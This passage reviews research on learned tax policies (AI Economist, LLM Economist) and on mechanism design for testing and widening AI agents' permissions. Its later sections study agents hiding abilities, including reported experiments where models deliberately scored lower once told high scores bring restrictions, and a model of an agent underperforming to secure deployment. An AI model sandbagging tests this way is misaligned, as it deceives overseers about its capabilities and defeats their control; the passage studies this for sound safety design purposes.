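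Yang and colleagues tried to remove the cause of the instability. Their planner calculates how a small change in the incentives would alter each agent's next learning step, and how the altered behaviour would then affect welfare. In one test, two of five agents had to pull a lever, losing 1 each, so that the other three could leave a room and gain 10 each. The planner found the best plan, which gives the two slightly more than 1 each, for a net total of about 26. A planner using ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded in only one of eight runs, because it received its reward for each round before the agents had changed their behaviour in response.

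The new method also did better on a smaller version of the tax problem. Yang and colleagues' reconstruction of the AI Economist ended no better than ordinary US federal tax rates, even when it introduced taxes gradually. They suspect that the gradual introduction is hard to tune. But the new method needs access to the agents' internal parameters or a good imitation of each agent, and a platform hosting other companies' agents would usually have neither.

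### The comparison with Saez's formula

The strongest conventional rival was a formula published by the economist Emmanuel Saez in 2001. It gives the best tax rate on an extra coin for someone who earns *z*:

rate = (1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *a* × *e*)

- *G* is the average importance that the planner gives to an extra coin for people who earn more than *z*.
- *a* describes the shape of the income distribution around *z*.
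- *e*, the elasticity, is the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1% more of each extra coin.

If *G* is 0.4 and *a* is 1.5, the rate is 31% for an elasticity of 0.87 but only 12% for an elasticity of 3. In the four-worker economy, a standard regression on the workers' incomes gave an elasticity of about 0.87, but the formula produced the most welfare when the researchers entered about 3.

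The gap arises mainly because the formula assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins made the best builder buy fewer materials. The price of materials fell, so the gatherers earned less even though their incomes were far below that bracket.

In a one-step economy without trade, where the assumptions of Saez's formula hold, the learned tax closely matched the formula's. In the full economy the learned tax did better, even though Zheng and colleagues set the formula's elasticity to the value that performed best.

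| Workers | Gain over Saez in weighted utility | Gain over Saez in equality × productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 12% |
| 10 | 2% | 8.6% |

An earlier version, *The AI Economist* by Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), reported a 16% gain in equality × productivity, but it measured that gain against a formula that used the regression estimate.

### How workers avoided tax

The workers learned to reduce their tax by moving income between years, though they couldn't hide it. If the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins and 10% above that, a worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax. One who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays 50 + 10 = 60. The best builders alternated between high and low incomes under both Saez's tax and the learned one, but not under US federal rates, which rise with income.

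The learned tax lost some revenue to this avoidance but still raised the most. Its planner had trained with workers who avoided tax this way, so its rates already accounted for this.

The 2020 version also tested a learned tax on people, who played a simplified game, without trade, for real money. In 111 usable games, the learned tax did about as well as Saez's tax on equality × productivity and better than every alternative on a measure that gave more weight to poorer players. The people also blocked one another's access to resources, which the simulated workers hadn't done, so a tax trained only on those workers couldn't have been adjusted for it.

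### Language-model workers and competing governments

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the trained networks with a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The model plays 100 workers, whose skills follow the distribution of US incomes and who have personas such as a teacher or an entrepreneur. Each worker chooses its weekly hours. In the main version, a worker's utility falls if the model judges that someone with that persona would be dissatisfied with the tax. The planner is also a language model, and can move each of seven tax rates by up to 20 percentage points a year. The workers and the planner try to improve their choices using past results in their prompts, without being retrained.

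The planner waits for the workers to adapt before it changes the tax again. The table shows how much this matters.

| Steps in a tax year | Share of the best attainable welfare |
|---|---|
| 8 | 62.3% |
| 16 | 64.9% |
| 64 | 84.9% |
| 128 | 90.0% |
| 256 | 90.0% |

The planner's tax raised welfare by 93% over US federal rates. The paper's abstract also reports an improvement on Saez, but in the detailed results the tax labelled Saez raised welfare by 114%. Karten and colleagues found that tax by searching for improvements around the language model's solution, so it was very unlikely to do worse, and the comparison mainly shows that a better tax existed close to the language model's. In *TaxAgent* (2025), however, a language-model planner beat Saez's formula and the other tax systems tested.

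Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers repeatedly elected each other and kept the third's utility about 25% below their own. Among 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose and fell with the quality of the winner's tax.

Other successors kept reinforcement learning but changed the information available to the planner. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to infer workers' hidden traits from their behaviour and predict their response to a tax. With four workers, the resulting planner achieved more equality than ordinary reinforcement learning at a similar level of productivity. The planner infers traits instead of asking workers to report them, but the incentive problem remains. If it taxes more heavily when it detects high skill, a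 skilled worker has a reason to look unskilled.

*Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds several governments that compete for capital. Capital barely moves between them when training begins, but its movement gradually increases until a government whose capital tax is 5 points above the average loses 5% of its capital each year. Governments change their taxes less often than households make decisions. With two governments, output was 4.1% higher and income inequality 5% lower than when every agent learned independently, but households consumed 4.8% less. With five governments, the method produced the least inequality and the highest consumption of the four methods tested, but also the lowest output.

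A planner can also test a tax in simulation before imposing it. In *Economic World Model* (2026), a language model proposes policies, simulates each one in a learned model of the economy, and picks the best. This method raised the planner's total reward by about 6% on a task where taxes were set to increase output. In a simulated epidemic, it reduced the fall in output from 11.65% to 10.36% when the planner controlled taxes, but made no real difference when the planner controlled pensions.

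### Testing a rule without a proof

The most serious objection to these mechanisms is that nobody has proved them incentive-compatible. Training revealed one way to avoid tax, but a more capable agent might find others. Agents could also influence what the planner learns. For example, a skilled worker might work less for a while so that the planner learns that high taxes sharply reduce output. The simulated workers could not gain from this during training, because their rewards covered only the current ten-year run.

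Existing theory is of limited help. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) studies a designer who infers agents' unknown costs from their behaviour, but it relies on the agents being in equilibrium under the current incentives. *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) cites proofs that a leader can't always get close to its best result when the follower acts strategically or noisily.

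Defenders can reply that Saez's formula has a proof only for an economy without trade or later years, and that workers avoided his tax too. A designer can also freeze a learned rule and train new agents solely to exploit it. This test can expose a bad rule before anyone depends on it, though it can't show that a rule is safe.

The results also depend on the simulator. Historical data can't show how people would respond to a new policy. Zheng and colleagues argue that their method avoids this standard problem because their simulated workers relearn under every tax. But the workers can respond only in ways the simulator allows, which don't include emigrating or hiding income. Karten and colleagues rely on a small language model's guess about how satisfied entrepreneurs would be. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), by the AI Economist researchers,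 acknowledges this limit. It calls the work a proof of concept and doesn't endorse using its policies in the real world.

Yang and colleagues note that simulated learners resemble future AI agents more closely than they resemble people. A marketplace for software agents could train its rules on the programs that will use it, which no tax authority can do with taxpayers. It would have to repeat the training whenever its customers changed their agents. A planner that kept learning after launch could not commit to fixed rules.

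Learned rules can also be hard to understand. The AI Economist's tax for four workers had its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest in the brackets on either side. Zheng and colleagues say they can't explain such patterns intuitively. A worker can easily calculate its bill for any one year, because that year's rule is seven numbers, but predicting how the network will change those numbers the next year is much harder. The designer can avoid this problem by publishing a fixed schedule, as in the experiment with people, but the tax then can't adapt to new conditions.

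Karten and colleagues consider language-model planners easier to interpret because they produce written explanations. Those explanations may be as unreliable as the bidders' written plans in Zhu and colleagues' auctions, so a legislature reviewing a learned tax would still need to test how the rates affect people.

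## Widening an AI agent's permissions step by step

In the tax simulations, the researchers specified what each worker wanted. A developer who trains a language model to act as an agent can't do this, because the agent's aims and abilities emerge from training and nobody knows them exactly. Developers therefore test an agent, give it some permissions, and perhaps widen them later. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) treats the rule linking test results to permissions as a mechanism, in which an agent may choose its results to influence its permissions. The paper's model has a single round. With more than one round, the case for widening permissions gradually depends on how fast the agent's private information goes out of date and whether the developer can keep its promises.

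### Abilities that an agent can hide but not fake

An agent's type in this model has four parts: the actions it can carry out, what it wants, what it believes about the world, and how much it will learn while doing the task. Bidders in an auction can overstate or understate their values, but an agent can only understate its abilities. For example, a strong chess player can lose on purpose to look weak. Bergemann and colleagues therefore use what economists call partial verification, where one type can claim to be another only if it could pass every test that the other could pass.

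The mechanism works as follows:

1. The agent, which knows its type, makes a report.
2. The developer recommends a plan, which gives an action for each thing the agent might learn, and attaches rewards to actions. A reward of minus infinity stands for a ban.
3. The agent privately learns something about the task.
4. The agent acts. Its payoff is its own satisfaction with the outcome plus the reward.

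Because the agent acts after reporting, the rules have to secure both honesty and obedience, which Myerson distinguished. The two have to be checked together, because an agent might gain by lying and then disobeying even if it would gain nothing by lying and then following the plan for the type it claimed to be, or by disobeying after an honest report.

Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle for this setting. If a developer can reach an outcome in equilibrium with any tests, messages and rewards, the developer can also reach it with a direct mechanism in which agents report honestly, the developer recommends only actions that the reported type can carry out, and agents obey. The proof simulates the original mechanism, as in the static case, but also requires every lie in the direct mechanism to match a move that was available in the original one. Otherwise, the original equilibrium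 wouldn't rule out the lie. This condition holds because a type that can pass for another can send every message that the other can send.

A report can be a test score, a proposed action that awaits approval, or conduct during a trial period, as well as an answer in an interview. Even an agent that doesn't understand the situation can behave in ways that look strategic, because selection alone can produce such behaviour if training repeatedly rewards one kind of test result.

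### When test results help

Suppose an agent runs computing jobs for a company. Each day the right number of machines is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, and only the agent learns it. The company's loss is the square of the difference between this number and the number of machines the agent runs. An agent with a bias of 10 prefers to run 10 more machines than the right number. The company can't check the right number, but it can limit how many machines the agent runs.

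For a bias of 10, the best limit is 90. This limit affects the agent only on days when the right number is above 80, and on those days the right number averages 90. In general, the best limit is 100 minus the bias.

Now suppose the agent is equally likely to be one of two types. The weaker type can coordinate at most 80 machines, and the stronger type at most 100. The company knows how bias varies with ability, but not which type of agent it has.

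| | Ideal limit for the weaker agent | Ideal limit for the abler agent | Best limits the company can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abler agent is less biased (10, against 40) | 60 | 90 | 60 and 90 |
| Abler agent is more biased (40, against 10) | 80 | 60 | 71 for both |

If the abler agent is less biased, it has no reason to deliberately fail a test, because that would lower its limit from 90 to 60. The weaker agent would like the limit of 90 but can't pass the test. The company therefore does as well as if it knew the agent's type.

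If the abler agent is more biased, the company would like to limit it to 60, but the agent can pass for the weaker one and get 80. An agent can evade any limit that falls as the test score rises by scoring lower, so the company does best to ignore the test and set one limit for every agent. The best common limit is 100 minus the square root of the average squared bias, or 100 − √((40² + 10²)/2) ≈ 71. The company's average loss is then about 11% higher than if it knew the agent's type.

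Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of abilities. If bias first rises with ability and then falls, the best rule sets the same limit for a range of agents of middling ability and relaxes it for those that prove exceptionally able.

A better understanding of agents could also let the company raise the common limit. The average squared bias equals the square of the average bias plus the variance, here 25² + 15². If the company learned that every agent had a bias of exactly 25, the variance would be zero and it could raise the limit from 71 to 75. Reducing the average bias would also let it raise the limit.

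The favourable result requires the company to know that abler agents are less biased, which is one of the main things a developer would want to find out. The company gets the unfavourable result only if it has nothing but permissions to offer. Under the general conditions that Bergemann and colleagues derive, it could also attach a large bonus to a high score. The abler agent would then accept a limit of 60, and the weaker agent couldn't claim the bonus.

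Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published policies that require stricter safeguards for more capable models. Where those safeguards limit what a model may do, a high score leads to fewer permissions, as in the second row of the table. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models deliberately did worse on a test after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. The incentive therefore seems to affect at least some existing models.

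### Scoring agents against one another

A company with several agents can use one agent's report to check another's. Suppose two agents inspect a program that is equally likely to be safe or flawed. If it's safe, neither finds a flaw. If it's flawed, exactly one of them finds the flaw, and each is equally likely to do so. Both agents want the company to release the program either way, but the company wants to release it only if it's safe.

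An agent that found nothing thinks the other also found nothing with probability 2/3. An agent that found the flaw is certain that the other found nothing. The company can therefore score each report by how well the beliefs that go with it predict the other agent's report:

score = 2 × (the probability that the reported type gives to the other's actual report) − (the sum of the squares of that type's probabilities)

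| Agent's report | Score if the other reports no flaw | Score if the other reports a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Flaw | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent that found nothing expects a reward of 5/9 for saying so and 1/3 for inventing a flaw. An agent that found the flaw gets 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for keeping quiet. Honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases. The company also adjusts the rewards to cancel the agents' wish for a release, and bans every action except the one that follows from the reports.

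Under the general theorem, if there are at least two agents and a finite number of types, the company can turn any plan the agents are able to carry out into an equilibrium, whatever the agents want. It does this by multiplying the scores by a number so large that no gain from lying can make up for a worse score.

The theorem requires the company to know what every possible type expects of the other agents, and it requires that no two types of the same agent have the same expectations. If a well-meaning agent and a badly biased one expect the same reports from their colleagues, the scores can't distinguish them. The theorem also assumes that rewards are free and unlimited, and it shows only that honesty is one equilibrium, not that the agents will settle on it. Bergemann and colleagues present the result as a benchmark and would prefer mechanisms that depend less on the details of beliefs.

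Having a finite number of types matters too. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) points out that if types vary continuously, the gain from a small lie may be proportional to its size, while the loss in score grows with the square of its size. Suppose a lie of size *x* brings a gain of *x* and a loss of 100*x*². A lie of 0.005 then gains 0.005 and loses only 0.0025. Larger rewards make the profitable lies smaller but never eliminate them.

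A less demanding version has some experimental support. Bergemann and colleagues describe work by Qiu, Carroll and Allen in which an expert model supplied the predictions, so the designer didn't need to know the agents' beliefs. Training on the resulting scores recovered most of the accuracy that language models had lost when researchers trained them to deceive.

### A whole course of action as one choice

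An agent that works for weeks makes thousands of decisions, each of which affects the next. Bergemann and colleagues say their static model can in principle cover this, because a whole course of action can count as a single action. The developer would then attach a reward to each possible course of action, and the theorems would apply unchanged.

They don't think this is enough. With two options at each of 100 steps, there are about 10³⁰ courses of action, so finding the best rewards is hopeless unless the problem has more structure. More fundamentally, a developer may revise the rules after seeing what the agent has done, which a list of rewards fixed in advance doesn't allow for.

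### How private information loses its value

The dynamic pivot mechanism maximizes total welfare. In 2014, Alessandro Pavan, Ilya Segal and Juuso Toikka instead looked for the long-term contract that is best for the designer. This is a screening problem, in which the designer offers terms that lead agents to reveal their types.

Suppose a provider sells computing time to a laboratory. The laboratory's value for each unit is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. Supplying *q* units costs *q*²/2 dollars, so one more unit costs about *q* dollars, and it would be efficient to sell 60 units to a laboratory that values them at $60 each.

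In a one-month contract, a laboratory with a value of $60 could claim a value of $59. It would get the same quantity on the same terms as a real $59 laboratory, but gain $1 more per unit. To keep it honest, the provider has to leave it at least that much gain, which economists call an information rent. Selling more to laboratories with a given value therefore raises the rent of all those with higher values. With evenly spread values, the extra rent for each additional unit costs the provider $100 minus the buyer's value. At a value of $60 this is $40, so the provider acts as if the unit were worth only $20 and sells 20 units instead of 60.

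Suppose the contract now runs for many months. Each month the laboratory's value keeps half its previous deviation from the $50 average and receives a new random shock. A laboratory that starts at $60 expects a value of $55 in the second month and $52.50 in the third. The impulse response measures how much a $1 difference in the first month changes the value in a later month. Here it is 1/2 in the second month, 1/4 in the third, and so on.

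The value of a lie at the start therefore halves each month, and so does the provider's reason to restrict sales.

| Month | Units withheld if the value starts at $60 | Units withheld if it starts at $80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.5 |

If the laboratory's value stays at $60, the laboratory gets 20 units, then 40, 50 and 55. Sales approach the efficient quantity but never reach it.

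The buyer earns no extra rent from news that arrives after the first month. As Bergemann and Välimäki explain, neither side knows this news when they sign the contract. The provider can therefore charge in advance for the right to buy more when the value is high. Gyms and phone companies do this when they combine a fixed fee with a price for each use.

The general formula replaces the total value created in each period with a dynamic virtual surplus:

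virtual surplus = agent's value + designer's value − *h* × *I* × *m*

- *h* is the share of agents whose initial type is higher, divided by the density of types at this agent's initial type. In the example it is 100 minus the initial value.
- *I* is the impulse response for the period.
- *m* is the amount by which the agent's value rises when its current type rises by one. In the example it is the number of units.

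The designer picks the decisions that maximize the expected discounted sum of these surpluses, then checks that no agent gains by lying. No agent does in the example, because a higher value in any month always leads to more units.

### Tian's model of staged autonomy

Tian's paper, revised in October 2026, extends this theory to AI agents that can hide abilities but not fake them, and whose actions the developer might not see. The agent's type can change each period. The developer decides what the agent is permitted to do, which is separate from what it is able to do, and commits at the start to rules for the whole relationship.

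Partial verification can create another kind of rent. In ordinary screening, an agent's gain can't rise with its type faster than its type raises the value of what it receives, because lower types would exaggerate. If lower types can't exaggerate, this constraint no longer applies. A developer who wants to give abler agents tighter limits can reward them for showing their ability, like the company that offers a bonus for a high score. Tian calls the additional gain a verification rent.

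Hidden action restricts which plans the developer can carry out, but adds no rent to the formula. A plan is useful only if the agent will follow it, and rewards can depend only on results that the developer observes.

In Tian's main application, the developer grants a level of autonomy *q*, and the agent then chooses how intensively to use it, *a*. Their payoffs before any payment are:

- agent: η*q* − (γ/2)(*a* − *ā*)²
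- developer: β*qa* − *q*²/2

Here η is the agent's type, *ā* is the intensity it prefers, and β and γ are fixed numbers. The developer wants more intensive use than the agent does but can offer only a limited reward for it.

This example uses γ = 1, β = 0.5 and *ā* = 0.2. The initial type is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and half its deviation carries over each period. The agent's type starts at 0.6 and happens to stay there. The table shows the agent's autonomy as a percentage of what the developer would grant if the developer knew the type and could control the agent's use directly.

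| Period | Unlimited rewards for use | Reward of at most 0.35 per unit of use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 71% | 71% |
| 3 | 86% | 83% |
| 4 | 93% | 88% |
| Eventually | 100% | 94% |

In the first column, the shortfall halves each period, as it did for the laboratory. In the second, the agent's autonomy outgrows the developer's ability to motivate the agent from the third period on, so part of the shortfall is permanent. The verification rent is zero throughout because higher types get more autonomy anyway and so have no reason to hide their type.

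Here, the developer restricts the agent's autonomy early on to reduce the information rent, and relaxes the restriction as the agent's initial knowledge goes out of date. This is an unusual reason to widen autonomy, because the developer isn't learning to trust the agent or rewarding it for behaving well. If the agent's type later falls, its autonomy can fall too.

The result therefore depends on types changing over time. If a type never changed, the impulse response would stay at 1 and the restriction would never ease. A fixed type may be the more accurate assumption for an agent whose weights stay the same after training. Gradual permissions could still make sense for such an agent, but they would have to be justified by what the developer learns from watching it.

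Watching the agent also affects its incentives. In another of Tian's applications, a test measures performance perfectly, and a higher score makes the developer less likely to deploy the agent. Suppose the agent values deployment at 1,000, each point on the test lowers its chance of deployment by one percentage point, and scoring *g* points below its ability reduces its payoff by *g*²/2. The agent then scores 10 points below its ability. If the developer acts on the result only half the time, the gap shrinks to 5 points. A better test can't hurt a developer who is free to ignore it, but acting on the results more often can make the agent perform worse.

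### When the developer can change the rules

In Tian's model, the developer keeps every promise. Tian leaves weaker commitment to future work. Real developers may find a promise hard to keep once they know more. In the earlier example, the company's more capable agent is the more biased one. Suppose the company wants an honest test score to plan its purchases, and promises a limit of 71 whatever the result. After a high score, it would rather cut the limit to 60. An agent that expects this will deliberately do worse on the test.

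Economists call this the ratchet effect. They observed it in planned economies, where a factory that exceeded its quota could expect a higher quota the next year, and so had reason to produce less than it could.

The ratchet effect undermines the ordinary revelation principle, because a designer who learns an agent's type can use it against the agent later, like the seller who couldn't make a binding contract for a second sale. Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, found a version of the principle for a designer who can commit only to the current period's rules. They separate what the agent reports from what the designer learns:

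1. The agent reports its type to the mechanism in private.
2. The mechanism announces a belief, meaning a probability for each possible type.
3. The current decision depends on the report only through this belief.

Doval and Skreta prove that mechanisms of this kind can reproduce every equilibrium outcome when there is one agent and the designer has short-term commitment. The agent participates and reports honestly, and the announced belief is the one the designer should hold. Given that belief, the designer must also want to carry out its later decisions. Another theorem covers types that change over time.

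For example, an independent evaluator could test the company's agent and publish only a grade. The weaker agent always gets a B, while the more capable one gets an A with probability 1/3 and a B otherwise. After an A the company knows it has the more capable agent, and after a B it thinks this is 40% likely. These beliefs average out to the original 50%, as correct beliefs must. In the second period the company will choose a limit of 60 after an A and 74 after a B, so it doesn't have to promise anything.

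The abler agent can be sure of a B by deliberately failing the test, so it won't risk an A unless it gains something. Suppose a B also means a limit of 74 in the first period. Removing the first-period limit after an A is then just enough to make honesty worthwhile. But the company's average loss over the two periods is then about 6% higher than with no test and a constant limit of 71. The company therefore has to decide how much to learn about the agent as part of the design, and sometimes it does best to learn nothing.

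The method also needs someone who can keep the report from the designer. A developer that runs the tests on its own computers sees every answer, so it can't credibly promise to know only the grade.

### Whether the terms fit AI systems

All of these models assume agents with preferences. Bergemann and colleagues offer three interpretations of this assumption for AI systems:

- Literally, a system's preferences are whatever training has reinforced.
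- Metaphorically, preferences are a compact description of consistent choices, whatever happens inside the system.
- Normatively, they are a standard that capable systems should approach, because markets exploit agents with inconsistent preferences.

The literal view doesn't help the designer much, because Bergemann and colleagues describe the preferences that emerge from training as opaque. They cite some evidence for the metaphorical view. GPT models often passed standard consistency tests when allocating a budget in a study by Chen and colleagues, and larger models made more consistent pairwise choices in a study by Mazeika and colleagues. If preferences shift with the prompt, the theory can still apply to each prompt separately.

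Consistency in such tests is not enough to design a mechanism, however. A designer also has to predict how an agent will respond to rewards and limits it has never faced, and whether it will behave in deployment as it did in the test. For example, a model could rank a thousand outcomes consistently and still not respond to a promise of wider permissions next month.

The word "reward" is also ambiguous. In training, a reward is a number that an algorithm uses to change the model, so it may change what the agent wants, whereas the theory assumes that rewards leave preferences unchanged. After training, there may be no such number. Bans and limits fit AI systems better because software can enforce them whatever the agent wants. Predicting how an agent will act within them still requires some idea of its aims.

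Of the two main models, the peer-scoring theorem treats rewards as free, while Tian's staged autonomy depends on their being costly. In Tian's model, the developer withholds autonomy only to reduce the agent's rent. If rewards cost nothing, the developer could grant the efficient level of autonomy from the first day. The result therefore suits a company that hires an agent from another firm better than one that trains its own, because the other firm wants to be paid and can refuse the contract.

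Bergemann and colleagues read the AI companies' safety policies as public promises about how test results will affect deployment. But the Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies they quote were already second versions, and a company that can rewrite its policy has the kind of short-term commitment that Doval and Skreta study. Unlike an ordinary employer or regulator, an AI developer can also retrain the agent between periods, so the agent that was tested may not be the one that receives the new permissions.
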